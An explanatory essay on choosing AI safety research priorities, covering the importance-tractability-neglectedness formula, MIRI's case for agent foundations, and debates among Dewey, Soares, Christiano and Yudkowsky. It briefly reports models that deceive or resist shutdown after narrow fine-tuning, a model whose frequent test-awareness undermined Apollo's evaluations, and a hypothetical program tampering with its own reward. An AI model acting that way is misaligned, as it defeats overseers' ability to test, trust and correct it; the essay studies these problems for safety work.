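# Which AI safety problems to work on first: foundational problems, tractable problems and governance

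## What counts as a research priority in AI safety, and what are the candidates?

AI safety is the field that aims to prevent serious harm from artificial intelligence. People in it run experiments on AI models, prove theorems about how a very capable machine would reason, draft laws and technical standards, and help governments negotiate. Alignment is the narrower technical problem of making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) traces the concern back at least to 1960, when the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that people should make sure a machine's purpose is one they really want.

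Alignment does not guarantee safety. A system that does what its user wants can still cause harm, such as by helping with a cyberattack, and a system that departs from its developers' intentions may harm nobody. The target of alignment is also loosely defined. Großmann cites the philosopher Iason Gabriel, who distinguished instructions, intentions, preferences, interests and values, any of which could be the target. A system that follows an instruction to the letter may work against the interests of the person who gave it. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) makes a related criticism from safety engineering, that AI developers avoid the work of safety when they treat a system as safe because it meets its intent.

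Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, place alignment within a formula from general risk analysis: risk = hazard × exposure × vulnerability. The multiplication signs mean only that the factors interact. The owners of a chemical plant can use less dangerous chemicals (hazard), build far from towns (exposure) or give workers protective clothing (vulnerability). For AI, Hendrycks and Mazeika classify alignment as a way to reduce the hazard, because it removes dangerous tendencies from the model itself. Monitoring lowers exposure, and robustness, the ability to withstand attacks and unusual situations, lowers vulnerability. Work on the surrounding society, such as defences against malicious use, can lower all three.

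Surveys of AI safety differ in what they include. *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025*, an annual catalogue from the research group Arb Research, covers only technical work against large unintended effects of future systems, and leaves out misuse and policy. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) reports the outcome of a meeting of more than 100 participants in May 2026. It sorts technical research into four areas: assessing risks, developing trustworthy systems, controlling systems after deployment, and making society resilient to the failures that happen anyway. Because both documents exclude policy research, the main alternative to technical work, neither can settle whether a new researcher should do technical work at all.

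A research priority is a problem that should get more effort before others do. Importance alone does not make a problem a priority, because the next researcher may be needed less on a grave problem that thousands of competent people already work on than on a smaller one that hardly anyone has taken up. The choice matters because the different kinds of safety work draw on a limited pool of people and often on the same funders. According to Manifund, a platform for charitable funding, Coefficient Giving (a philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy) said in September 2026 that it had committed $351 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2025. It also funds governance work, and its *Request for Proposals* offered grants that typically run from $200,000 to $2 million a year.

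### Three kinds of work

A foundational problem is a basic question about agency, reasoning, values or learning whose answer other safety work may depend on. Much of the research on these problems is called agent foundations, the mathematical and philosophical study of how an ideal or very capable agent reasons and decides. One project concerns "tiling agents", AI systems that can modify themselves or build their own successors. According to *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025*, its researchers study how an aligned system might turn itself into an unaligned one, and look for constructions that would prevent this.

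Part of the difficulty is logical. Suppose an agent accepts a change to itself only after proving that the changed version will act well. If the new version also acts on what it can prove, the old version must trust that whatever the new one proves is true. But by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency, so the agent cannot fully justify trusting a successor that reasons as it does. Researchers can work on this problem with pen and paper, and a solution would be a theorem or a design principle. Another foundational programme, the learning-theoretic agenda, aims for a mathematical theory of agents that covers both humans and AI systems and defines exactly what it means for two of them to be aligned.

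Empirical alignment work is safety research that experiments on existing AI models. A good example is the study of emergent misalignment, in which researchers train a model further on a single narrow antisocial task and then test it on other matters. The model may deceive, resist shutdown, give harmful advice or express extremist sympathies, although the extra training never directly taught or rewarded any of these. Such an experiment needs a model, training examples and test questions, and other groups can repeat or vary it soon after publication. *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025* lists 17 outputs on emergent misalignment for the year, against 4 on tiling agents. The lists are incomplete, and paper counts measure activity, not necessarily progress.

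AI governance is research and practice on the laws, institutions, norms and agreements that shape how people build and use AI. Coefficient Giving counts policy, law, international coordination, strategic analysis and "technical AI governance" among the projects it will fund. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) is an example of governance work. It belongs to a series mandated by the countries at the 2023 AI Safety Summit in Bletchley, England. More than 100 experts contributed to the 2026 edition, with full discretion over the content, and 29 nations, the United Nations, the OECD and the European Union each nominated a member of its advisory panel. The report gives governments that may disagree about policy a common account of what AI systems can do, what risks are emerging and how well the safeguards work, but it doesn't set rules.

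Social science belongs with governance here, since both study people and organisations more than machines. Casper and colleagues, for instance, call for real-world trials of how AI products affect users' mental health, with a gradual rollout like those drug regulators require. They also argue that institutions matter because many recent AI incidents could have been prevented with existing methods, which developers lacked sufficient incentives to adopt.

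Some projects fit more than one category. Engineers could build hardware that lets a company or a state prove that it is keeping a commitment about AI without revealing its trade secrets. Casper and colleagues include such hardware in their technical agenda, though its only use is to make agreements enforceable. A developer might also write a "constitution" for a model, a document in ordinary language that sets out values and rules, and then train the model to follow it. This is empirical work on a question that moral philosophers would recognise as theirs.

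### What "near-term versus foundational" mixes together

Debates about priorities often arrange all this work along one line, with near-term, practical research at one end and long-term, foundational research at the other. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, took apart an earlier version of that line, which divided researchers on AI's ethical and social effects into a "near-term" and a "long-term" camp. They found that a single author could use a different criterion for each half. The policy researcher Miles Brundage had defined near-term issues by date, as those society is grappling with today, and long-term issues by capability, as those that arise only or mainly once AI is much more advanced. In place of the two camps they propose four dimensions, each of them a matter of degree:

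- capabilities: whether the concern is with today's AI systems or with much more advanced ones;
- impacts: whether the effects on society come at once or much later;
- certainty: whether those effects are well understood or speculative;
- extremity: whether to consider effects of every size or to give preference to very large ones.

The impacts of an AI capability can last long after the capability first appears. Algorithms already in use could entrench inequality for generations, and apps that rely on personal data may be permanently changing what people expect of privacy. Dividing research into only near-term and long-term camps leaves no clear place for these distant effects of present technology. Prunkl and Whittlestone focus their own research on this area because they think others have neglected it.

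A person may pick a problem for the certainty or the extremity of its harms, and these reasons conflict because the largest harms that people fear from AI are also among the most speculative. The computer scientist Andrew Ng once compared worrying about advanced AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, a problem nobody can work on productively because nobody has set foot there. Open Philanthropy, by contrast, wrote in 2016 that, other things equal, it was more interested in developments that would affect more people and more deeply. Moral views also influence the choice. A person who thinks that help should go first to the worst off in society will probably choose to work on AI and social justice, whatever they believe about the certainty of larger dangers.

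The confusion has led people to misunderstand each other's arguments. In 2016 Oren Etzioni, an AI researcher, used a survey of experts to argue that superintelligent AI was no threat, because few of them expected it soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book Etzioni was answering, had never made an argument that depended on it arriving soon. Prunkl and Whittlestone interpret Etzioni and Bostrom as disagreeing about how important and how feasible it was to work on the risk now, which a survey about dates could not resolve.

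The word "foundational" refers to how abstract the work is, which none of the four dimensions measures. A problem can be both foundational and near-term, because "foundational" describes a kind of question and "near-term" describes a harm or a technology.

What it would mean for a trained model to have a goal, and how anyone could tell, is as abstract a question as any in agent foundations. In their glossary, Casper and colleagues define alignment as making an AI system meet intended behaviour, goals and values, and add that current emphasis tends to be on behaviour. Behaviour is the part that testers can observe. They also describe a 2026 evaluation of Anthropic's Claude 4.6 by Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models. The model remarked so often that it might be in a test that Apollo concluded its evaluations could not offer reliable evidence of actual alignment. How a model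 behaves when it suspects a test may not show what, if anything, it is aiming at. Developers base release decisions partly on such tests, so this foundational problem has consequences this year.

The reverse case is weak-to-strong generalization, in which researchers use a weaker model to supervise a stronger one. Typically, a small model labels a set of examples, making some mistakes, and researchers train a larger model on those labels. They then measure whether the larger model copies the mistakes or does the task better than its supervisor. These are ordinary laboratory experiments on existing models, but the small model stands in for humans and the large one for a future system whose work humans can no longer check. Hendrycks and Mazeika argue more generally for aiming practical research at systems nobody has built yet. They compare it to saving for retirement, which helps even when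 a person starts decades ahead and doesn't know the details. Researchers without access to such systems can still build benchmarks that others will adopt, expose dead ends, and design safety in early.

### The importance, tractability and neglectedness formula

These distinctions describe problems without ranking them. For ranking, many people in AI safety start from a formula that came out of charitable giving. Holden Karnofsky developed the first version around 2013 at GiveWell Labs, the project that became Open Philanthropy, and Owen Cotton-Barratt gave it a quantitative form in late 2014, according to the EA Forum's *ITN framework*, a reference entry on a discussion site for the effective altruism movement. The three factors are ratios:

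importance = good done ÷ percentage of the problem solved

tractability = percentage of the problem solved ÷ percentage increase in effort

neglectedness = percentage increase in effort ÷ extra person (or dollar)

Multiplying importance, tractability and neglectedness gives the good done per extra person or dollar, which is what someone choosing a problem wants to know. "Percentage of the problem solved" cancels between the first two factors, and "percentage increase in effort" cancels between the last two.

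The best-known guide to using the formula is *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours. It calls the factors scale, solvability and neglectedness. Scale is how much good it would do to solve the whole problem. Solvability is the fraction of the remaining problem that doubling the effort would solve. Neglectedness depends on how much effort the problem already gets, and it matters because people tend to take the best opportunities first. For example, mass immunisation of children is extremely effective, but governments and large foundations already pursue it vigorously, so a new donor may do more good elsewhere.

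Two hypothetical problems illustrate the arithmetic. Solving problem A would reduce the risk of catastrophe by 10 percentage points, for example from 30% to 20%. Fifty people work on it, and doubling their effort would solve 1% of it. Solving problem B would reduce the risk by 2 percentage points. A thousand people work on it, and doubling their effort would solve 10% of it.

| | Problem A | Problem B |
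|---|---|---|
| Importance: points of risk removed per 1% solved | 0.1 | 0.02 |
| Tractability: percentage solved per 1% more effort | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| Neglectedness: percentage more effort per extra person | 2 | 0.1 |
| Product: points of risk removed per extra person | 0.002 | 0.0002 |

One more person adds about 0.002 points by working on A and 0.0002 by working on B. A is five times as important and twenty times as neglected, so it comes out ahead by a factor of ten (5 × 20 ÷ 10), even though B is ten times as tractable and would be chosen on tractability alone.

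A's lead over B depends on an uncertain estimate. If doubling the effort on A solved 0.1% of it instead of 1%, the two problems would tie, and few people could say with confidence which figure is right for a hard theoretical question. 80,000 Hours scores each factor on a logarithmic scale where two points represent a factor of ten. Its staff are reasonably confident in a ranking when the totals differ by four points or more, a factor of a hundred, and regard a difference of three or less as a close call. A leads by two points, so by that standard it is a close call. The percentages in the example are realistic enough. *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems*, where the organisation first put solvability into numbers, suggested that doubling the effort might reduce the damage by 10 to 100% where progress is easy, and solve about 1% more where it is slow.

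The calculation also divides the gain from a doubling equally among the new people. 80,000 Hours thinks it more likely that returns diminish logarithmically, so that each doubling solves the same share of the problem and early recruits contribute more than later ones. If so, the next person adds about 0.0029 points on A and 0.00029 on B, and A still ranks above B.

The advice changes for a large group. Under logarithmic returns, a group does best when it divides its people in proportion to importance times tractability, which for A and B is a ratio of one to two. Of the 1,050 people in the example, 350 should therefore work on A and 700 on B. The next recruit should go to A, and 300 people should move there from B if they can. So A can be the higher priority even though most people should work on B. In what 80,000 Hours calls the portfolio approach, the members of a group ask what the ideal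 allocation would be and in which direction the present one should move.

How broadly someone defines a problem can also affect its score. Narrow problems tend to score better than broad ones because whoever defines them can pick out the promising part, as "malaria" does better than "global health". A comparison of "AI governance" as a whole with one well-chosen alignment experiment would favour the experiment for that reason alone. *Pragmatic AI Safety*, a 2022 series by Hendrycks and a co-author, avoided this mismatch by rating individual research problems, giving each one to three dots for importance, neglectedness and tractability. Teaching models not to seek more power than they need got three, three and two dots respectively, and building AI systems that can do original moral philosophy got three, three and one. The series reported that nobody was working on the moral philosophy problem,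 so the exact formula fails there because adding one person to zero is an infinite percentage increase.

*Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* argues that tractability should seldom decide a comparison by itself. Its main assumption is logarithmic returns. Importance can differ by more than tractability does, easily by a factor of 300 between causes. The exceptions are problems that nobody has a feasible plan for solving, and critics of foundational research often say that its problems are of this kind.

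The formula also depends on three assumptions that people in the field dispute. The first is that benefits add up, so the value of solving one problem does not depend on whether the others are solved. This is false if several problems must all be solved to get the benefit, and Großmann argues that success at one level, such as aligning a single system, does not guarantee success at the next. The second is that someone can estimate tractability in advance. 80,000 Hours calls it typically the hardest factor to score, because it requires predicting the future instead of measuring what exists. The third is that progress itself does no harm, since the formula has no term for such harm. Hendrycks and Mazeika warn that naive attempts to advance AI safety can backfire.

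## Must the foundational problems be solved first?

The assumption that benefits add up fails if one problem is a prerequisite, because nobody can reach the overall goal without solving it. The best-known claim of this kind in AI safety comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, California. Its researchers argued that people could not safely build a machine smarter than themselves until they had answered basic questions about how such a machine should reason.

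Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, set out MIRI's plan for working on the foundational problems. They asked how to build an agent that reliably pursues the goals people give it, how to specify good goals, and how to make the agent cooperate while its programmers correct their mistakes. They chose problems that researchers could start on at once, that few others were studying, that mattered for alignment in particular, and that would be unsafe to hand over to an AI system. According to MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014), six supporting papers covered the main problem areas in more detail. In 2016 MIRI, though the chief advocate of solving foundational problems first, added a second agenda on systems that learn from data, and announced in *New paper* (2016) that it would take up about half of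 the researchers' time.

### The argument, step by step

In 2017 Daniel Dewey, who led Open Philanthropy's work on technical AI safety, tried to write the argument down. The organisation had spent more than 100 hours on detailed versions without finding one that seemed both persuasive and true to MIRI's views, so Dewey fell back on a simple one:

1. Advanced AI will have a huge effect on the world, and with many plausible systems people will be unable to intervene once the system is capable enough.
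2. Nobody has a satisfactory account of how an AI system should reason and make decisions, and designers who lack one will probably make many mistakes.
3. Even minor mistakes in the design of an advanced system are likely to cause catastrophic misalignment.
4. Without such an account, therefore, designers will probably make enough mistakes to cause a catastrophe.

MIRI's favourite illustration of the second step was chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play it, because each step of a calculation follows necessarily from the one before and no move in chess does. In 1950 Claude Shannon described how a computer could play perfectly by working through the tree of all possible moves and replies. No computer can search the whole tree, and Deep Blue, the program that beat the world champion, came 46 years after Shannon's paper. But the tree defined what programmers' shortcuts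 were supposed to approximate. Soares and Fallenstein thought AI researchers were in Poe's position with regard to general intelligence.

Nate Soares explained for MIRI in 2015 that its researchers looked for gaps in their understanding by asking what they would still be unable to solve if the challenge were far simpler. Suppose someone has a computer the size of Jupiter and wants only to fill the universe with as much diamond as possible. Programmers know in principle how to write a program that, with unlimited computing power, maximises a score that comes out of a box. The program considers every possible explanation of the box's behaviour, discards those that do not fit, and picks the actions that the remaining ones predict will score highest. But if the program can reach inside the box, its best plan is probably to break in and tamper with the score. To make real diamond, it would have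 to identify the carbon atoms in its own model of the world and count the bonds between them. It would also have to keep the same goal after discovering that atoms consist of smaller particles. Nobody knew how to write such a program, even with unlimited computing power.

MIRI argued that testing alone would not make up for this ignorance. In 2002 Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used an evolutionary search program to design an oscillating circuit. One of its solutions lacked the capacitors that a human engineer would use. Instead, it used the tracks on the circuit board as a radio receiver and amplified a signal from a nearby computer. If they had tested designs on a simulated board without radio waves, they would never have discovered this possibility.

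Soares, then MIRI's executive director, accepted Dewey's version as a decent summary but rewrote the third step. He said that many choices that look small early in the design can make the resulting system extremely hard to align. His example was the early-1970s decision to mark the end of a piece of text in the C programming language with a special character instead of storing its length at the start. Decades later, that decision was still a major source of security holes. Soares did not think that an advanced AI's code had to be free of bugs or proven safe. He expected that a careful team that failed would most likely either be unable to build the system at all or see plainly that the system was misaligned and not know how to fix it.

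This argument is more believable than the original but weaker, because a team that can see that its system is misaligned may still decide not to use it, so catastrophe no longer follows from the mistake alone. The argument also needs a premise missing from the four steps, that only a foundational account would keep the mistakes few enough or expose them in time.

Soares and Fallenstein worried that the account might not arrive in the ordinary course of building AI. They granted that in many fields application has come before theory, but a method of reasoning could be good enough to build a powerful system and still be wrong in ways that matter. They illustrated this with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, although both do better if they cooperate than if they both betray. Suppose an AI system plays against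 an exact copy of itself. If it uses standard causal reasoning, it treats the copy's choice as fixed, because neither can influence the other, and betrays. The copy reasons identically, so both betray and do worse than if they had cooperated. Developers could build very capable systems on such reasoning without ever being forced to correct it.

### Two of the problems

The first of the two is logical uncertainty. For example, a sealed box might have one opening at the top and two at the bottom, with a very complicated chain of ramps and levers inside that carries a ball from the top to one of the two exits. Probability theory can describe someone who is unsure which machine is in the box. But it assumes that anyone who knew the exact design would also know where the ball comes out, because the answer follows logically from the design. A real person could study the whole design and still not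 know, since working it out might take years.

The difficulty comes from the rule that if statement A logically implies statement B, then B must be at least as probable as A. To obey this rule for every pair of statements, a reasoner must know every implication, including those whose shortest proof is too long for anyone to write down. A reasoner with limited time will break the rule somewhere, and standard theory does not explain which violations are harmless. One partial remedy is to treat each assignment of true or false to the statements as possible until a contradiction turns up. The reasoner then needs starting probabilities for these assignments. Marcus Hutter and colleagues defined attractive ones, but Will Sawin and Abram Demski proved that no program can approximate them.

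An AI system that checks whether a plan is safe, or what a piece of software will do, may have all the facts but too little time to work out their consequences. It then has to estimate, and if its estimates are unreliable, so is its judgement that the plan is safe. In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI made progress on this problem with a method called logical induction. It treats the probabilities of logical statements as market prices, and revises them so that no efficiently computable trading strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had earlier worked along MIRI's lines, pointed out that logical induction had reliability problems similar to those of ordinary machine learning, which researchers would also have to solve before anyone could rely on the method.

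The second problem is how an agent can reason about a successor smarter than itself. MIRI named it Vingean reflection, after the writer Vernor Vinge, who stressed how hard it is for people to predict the behaviour of greater minds. If the agent could work out what its successor would do in every situation, the successor would not be smarter, so the agent has to rely on a general argument, such as "it reasons as I do, and my reasoning is sound, so its reasoning is sound". Agents that accept only proofs then face the same logical barrier as tiling agents, the self-modifying systems described earlier.

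Löb's theorem makes the barrier precise. It applies to formal systems strong enough for arithmetic. If such a system can prove "if A is provable in this system, then A is true", it can prove A itself. A system that could prove this conditional for every statement A could prove it for "0 = 1", and could therefore prove that 0 = 1. A system that trusts all its own proofs in this sense is therefore inconsistent. An agent can safely trust a successor that uses a weaker logic than its own, but then each generation can prove less than the one before.

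If the first very powerful AI comes out of a series of self-improvements, the outcome would depend on how well the original system judged its successors. Soares and Fallenstein compared verifying that a military drone obeys certain rules with verifying an artificial general who must run an entire war. They conceded that practical systems will use probabilities more than proofs, but replied that many of the same obstacles reappear in early attempts at a probabilistic logic. They did not show that a system built by the usual methods would fail because of these obstacles. In 2017 Soares said that MIRI studied logical uncertainty because any system that reasons realistically about the world must cope with it, and because people who understood such reasoning would be better placed to deal with many kinds of failure. He said the work was not motivated by a particular accident.

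### Does safety need a full theory, clearer concepts, or just some help from theory?

Rice and Manheim (2022) collected arguments for working on "highly reliable agent designs", MIRI's name for the part of agent foundations that deals with reasoning and decision-making. They drew on papers, online forums and conversations, and found that even researchers in the field disagreed about how the work was supposed to reduce risk. Their paper, *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs*, separates four arguments, which make claims of three different strengths.

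The weakest claim is that theory helps. Wei Dai, who proposed a decision theory that MIRI built on, argued, for example, that research on decision theory helps people understand failures that come from flawed decision procedures. Someone can accept this and still think other work should come first.

A stronger claim is that alignment is hopeless without conceptual clarity. MIRI calls the work of gaining that clarity "deconfusion". For example, people were once confused about infinity and electromagnetism, and later learned to reason about them coherently. Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, compared aligning an advanced AI without such clarity to aiming a rocket at the Moon before anyone had invented calculus. On this view, researchers may never need a finished theory, as long as they become much less confused than they are now.

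The strongest claim is that safety requires a full, precise theory of rational agency. Rice and Manheim distinguish two versions of this claim. Let P(x) mean that people can understand and predict the behavior of AI system x to a satisfying degree.

precise specification: there is some x for which P(x) is true

prediction: P(x) is true for every x

A theory of the first kind would let people build at least one advanced system that they understand, so it would help only if developers chose to build that system. A theory of the second kind, the prediction version, would apply to whatever developers built, including systems whose inner workings are opaque. Rice and Manheim found no MIRI researcher who argued for this version, though the alignment researcher John Wentworth did.

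Most of the quoted statements from MIRI staff make the middle claim. Demski, who had joined MIRI by then, even doubted that a "true rationality" exists. He worked on agent foundations because safety work seemed fairly hopeless to him while people were still so confused. Showing that no full theory is possible therefore does not answer MIRI's main argument. But the example of Shannon and chess shows only that theory can help a great deal, not that alignment is impossible without it.

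The middle claim has its own critics. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, argued that theories of rationality will never be precise enough for people to build several further layers of reasoning on them, as engineers do with physics. Richard Ngo pointed out that machine learning research also reduces confusion, so a need for clarity does not establish a need for agent foundations. *We are confused about agency* recommends more narrowly that researchers who want to improve safety work on the confusions that matter for it. For instance, a theory of concepts might help people read what a learning system knows. An opposing view is that new paradigms come from following up the clearest anomalies wherever they lie, and that nobody can tell beforehand which ones will matter for safety.

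Rice and Manheim also express the case for prioritizing this research as a logical formula, which requires that AI safety matters, that some kind of theory helps to align advanced AI, and that research on the safety of machine learning is unpromising. Most of the argument since 2014 has been about the last condition.

### How much depends on another route

A small calculation shows why it matters so much. Suppose success needs both a foundational result, with probability f = 0.05, and practical work that turns the result into a safe system, with probability p = 0.6. If the two are independent, then

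chance of success = f × p = 0.05 × 0.6 = 0.03

Raising f by one percentage point, to 0.06, adds 0.006 to the chance of success, while raising p by one point, to 0.61, adds 0.0005. A one-point gain on the foundational result therefore raises the chance of success 12 times as much as a one-point gain on the practical work.

Now let r be the probability that some other route makes the foundational result unnecessary. Practical work still has to succeed on either route, so

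chance of success = p × [f + (1 − f) × r]

If r = 0.5, this comes to 0.6 × 0.525 = 0.315. A percentage point on the foundational result now adds 0.003 and a percentage point on the practical work adds 0.00525, so the ratio of the first gain to the second falls from 12 to about 0.6.

| Probability that another route works (r) | Overall chance of success | Value of a point on f, relative to a point on p |
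|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03 | 12 |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 3.7 |
| 0.25 | 0.17 | 1.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.32 | 0.6 |
| 0.9 | 0.54 | 0.07 |

With these invented figures, the two kinds of work are equally valuable, point for point, when r is about 0.35. Two people could agree about how hard the foundational problems are and still choose different careers because one puts r at 0.1 and the other at 0.5.

The table shows how much a point is worth, but not how much effort it takes to gain one. If raising f by a point takes twenty times as much effort as raising p by a point, practical work is the better choice even when r is zero. Researchers can also try to raise r by looking for another route. A point on r always adds 0.0057 here, nearly as much as a point on f adds in the strict case where both results are necessary. Someone who accepts the prerequisite argument therefore has to believe that people who look for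 another route are unlikely to find one, as well as that none is known yet.

### Dewey's assessment and Soares's reply

Dewey agreed with MIRI that the existing formal accounts of reasoning were unsatisfying, that some plausible design mistakes would be catastrophic, and that people should be very worried about an advanced AI unless they had a description of how it worked that made them confident in it. But he doubted that MIRI's research would supply that description, for three reasons.

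Dewey could find no case where anyone had used a complete set of axioms for an AI system to predict, explain or fix a problem in a real system. AIXI, Hutter's mathematical definition of an ideal agent with unlimited computing power, was the nearest thing to what MIRI wanted, but it did not seem to have been useful in this way. Two accomplished machine learning researchers had told Dewey that AIXI inspired their work, but he thought inspiration was a much weaker case than the one MIRI was making.

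Dewey's second reason was that few AI researchers supported the work. Open Philanthropy had asked seven computer science professors and a graduate student, along with its own technical advisers, to review five of MIRI's papers. Some reviewers found parts of the work novel and impressive, but Open Philanthropy tentatively concluded that the work had little potential to reduce risk compared with other technical research. As evidence against relying on such reactions, Dewey noted that few professional philosophers had taken up what he believed was a very significant advance by MIRI in philosophical decision theory.

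Because of these two doubts, he put the chance at about 20% that mature work of MIRI's kind would significantly help researchers build aligned systems, if little other alignment research took place. His third reason, that another approach looked better, lowered his estimate to about 10%. In that approach, which drew on Christiano's work, people would train AI systems to reason in ways that match human examples or earn human approval, and to check with people when unsure. An AI system with only the vaguest grasp of human wishes would still know that its user does not want to die. If it starts with a roughly right idea of those wishes, it will ask questions and accept correction, so its understanding can improve.

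Dewey wanted enough of MIRI's research to continue for people to find out whether it mattered, because if it did, hardly anyone else would be doing it. He thought MIRI's size at the time was about right for this.

In reply, Soares largely accepted the point about AIXI, which he thought had had little influence because it combined ideas the field was already using. He named the work of Shannon, Alan Turing and Thomas Bayes as better examples of useful basic theory. Hardly anyone tries to build a perfect Bayesian reasoner, but probability theory lets researchers say when a learning algorithm should work and what it can never learn. He expected a good theory of logical uncertainty to be useful in the same way, and thought that without one designers would rely on guesswork for many important decisions.

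In his reply, Soares answers the objection that ideal theories are too impractical to use, but he does little to show that such theory must come first. A MIRI colleague reported that Soares thought the alternatives mostly looked harder than MIRI's own research. Wei Dai added that Christiano's approach might look promising only because fewer people had examined it. He also worried that an AI system whose human overseers forbade dangerous techniques would lose out to a rival whose overseers did not care.

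### Christiano's case for working with known methods

Christiano had published a more general argument in 2016. He thought there was a more than 10% chance that people would build AI able to match human behaviour by scaling up and refining existing techniques, without learning anything fundamentally new about intelligence. He called this "prosaic" AI and said it should probably be the largest focus of alignment research. He argued that researchers already had the basic methods, so they could study the problem almost as well as if such AI existed. It was also the scenario in which advanced AI was most likely to arrive soon, when safety work would be most urgent. If developers used different methods, he still expected the alignment problems to have a lot in common with those of prosaic AI.

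Some MIRI researchers considered prosaic AI impossible to align. Christiano answered that a claim of impossibility has to rule out every solution anyone might ever think of, and that no argument he had seen came close. If the claim was true, he wanted strong evidence for it as early as possible, so that developers would know they could not catch up on alignment after building such a system and would have to agree not to build it.

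In the discussion of Dewey's assessment, a MIRI staff member quoted Christiano's summary of the disagreement. Christiano gave about a 50-50 chance that his overall approach could work, and described MIRI's answer as "obviously not". In the calculation above, r would be near 0.5 for Christiano and near zero for MIRI.

By 2022 Christiano was replying directly to Yudkowsky, who had argued that humanity would have to align the first dangerously powerful AI on the first critical try. *AGI Ruin* (Yudkowsky, 2022) compares the methods likely to be available with the sigmoid, a formula that researchers used in neural networks for decades before they settled on a much simpler and better one. Yudkowsky did not call alignment impossible, but he expected that people would have to do it with the first complicated methods they found, without the textbook that a century of research would produce.

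In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) accepted that people would have to get alignment right on the first critical try, but argued that they could learn from experiments before then. For example, researchers can build small models of alignment failures and try out remedies on them. He thought the danger came from institutions, because companies could build valuable products without solving alignment, so nothing would force them to solve it in time. He also disputed that MIRI's lack of success showed how hard the problem was. Society had put very little effort into it, and he thought MIRI would fail on most problems that established research fields routinely solve.

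Although Christiano was confident in other routes, he did not think the danger was small. AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano* gives his rough estimate of a 10% chance of a narrow kind of failure, in which people try to build an AI that does what they want and the AI isn't even trying to. He acknowledged that many people worried about AI would give a higher figure.

### Soares's charge that most plans miss the hard part

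Soares restated the case in 2022 in a way that depends less on MIRI's own programme. He expected a "sharp left turn", in which an AI system's abilities would at some point suddenly begin to extend far beyond its training but its alignment would not. He compared this to human evolution, which selected people for leaving descendants, although people later invented birth control. *A central AI alignment problem* (Soares, 2022) treats aiming such a system at any target at all as harder than choosing the target.

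In July 2022 Soares asked whether each of about a dozen research plans would solve this problem if it succeeded. One plan was to train AI systems to be truthful and then ask them whether they were plotting anything. He replied that knowing how to keep a system truthful through the turn would already solve the main difficulty, and that the plan did not explain how to do it. Another was to divide AI into many narrow services, none of them dangerous. He thought the services would either be too weak to matter or include one that contained the whole problem. He objected on similar grounds to the idea of a broad target, which Dewey had found attractive, saying that some goals may be easier to hit than others but that this does not explain how to aim a system at them.

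He thought more highly of Wentworth's search for a common mathematical format behind all concepts. It would solve a large part of the problem if its main hypothesis were true, though he did not expect it to be. He also endorsed interpretability, the study of what goes on inside AI models, but thought most researchers' goals were too modest to let them understand and reshape a mind after the turn. He predicted "death by problem not assailed", meaning a fatal outcome from a problem that researchers had not tackled.

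Christiano agreed that many alignment projects made no progress on the key difficulties, partly because people gravitate to whatever is most tractable. Others have used surveys and publication counts to make the same criticism. But Christiano disagreed about the turn. Developers train their systems continuously as abilities grow, so he saw no reason to expect one drastic leap from low to high intelligence that alignment would have to survive unaided.

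Soares presented most of the plans as imaginary dialogues with their supporters, and warned that he had probably misrepresented some of them. His test is also better for comparing research directions than for showing that a problem must be solved first. If abilities grow gradually, a plan that fails his test may still be enough. The directions he approved of were also moving slowly. Three to six people were doing the theoretical work at MIRI that he credited, and he expected that, at the pace of the previous decade, they would need a century to reach the understanding of minds that alignment requires. More researchers, or early breakthroughs that led to others, might shorten that, although some stages of research have to wait for earlier ones. For anyone who expects advanced AI much sooner, this estimate makes delaying AI at least as attractive as doing the theory, and MIRI later turned to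 policy.

### The argument since 2025

Yudkowsky and Soares brought the argument to a general audience in September 2025 with their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *IABIED Book Review* quotes its thesis that everyone will die if anyone builds a superintelligent machine with techniques and an understanding of AI at all like today's. The chapter on the AI companies' alignment work is titled "An Alchemy, Not a Science", according to *Resources for Chapter 11* on the book's companion website. The condition about present understanding is the second step of the old argument, but it now serves as a reason not to build the machine instead of a reason to do foundational research.

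Critics objected to the book's certainty. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complained that it offered vague theoretical arguments, parables and analogies instead of evidence. All three work at Mechanize, an AI company, and were responding to people who had told them their work would destroy the world. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* accepts that an AI takeover is plausible but rejects Yudkowsky's case for putting the chance above 98%. A lower probability doesn't necessarily make foundational work less valuable, since a prerequisite matters in any world where people have a realistic chance of meeting it. But the claim that disaster is nearly certain depends on ruling out every other route to safety, and that premise has the least support.

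Alex Altair, who works on agent foundations, defended the research itself in *Agent foundations* (Altair, 2025). Altair describes days spent reading mathematics, pacing and trying to prove theorems, and sees no need for experiments. The powerful agents that the theory is about do not exist yet, and building one to study it would be too dangerous. Altair thinks that existing AI models do not show the phenomenon being studied, and that researchers already have the facts they need but have not yet understood them. Altair compares the work to the theory of computation. In 1936 Turing worked out, without running experiments, what computers can and cannot do, and people designed general-purpose programming languages before they had general-purpose computers.

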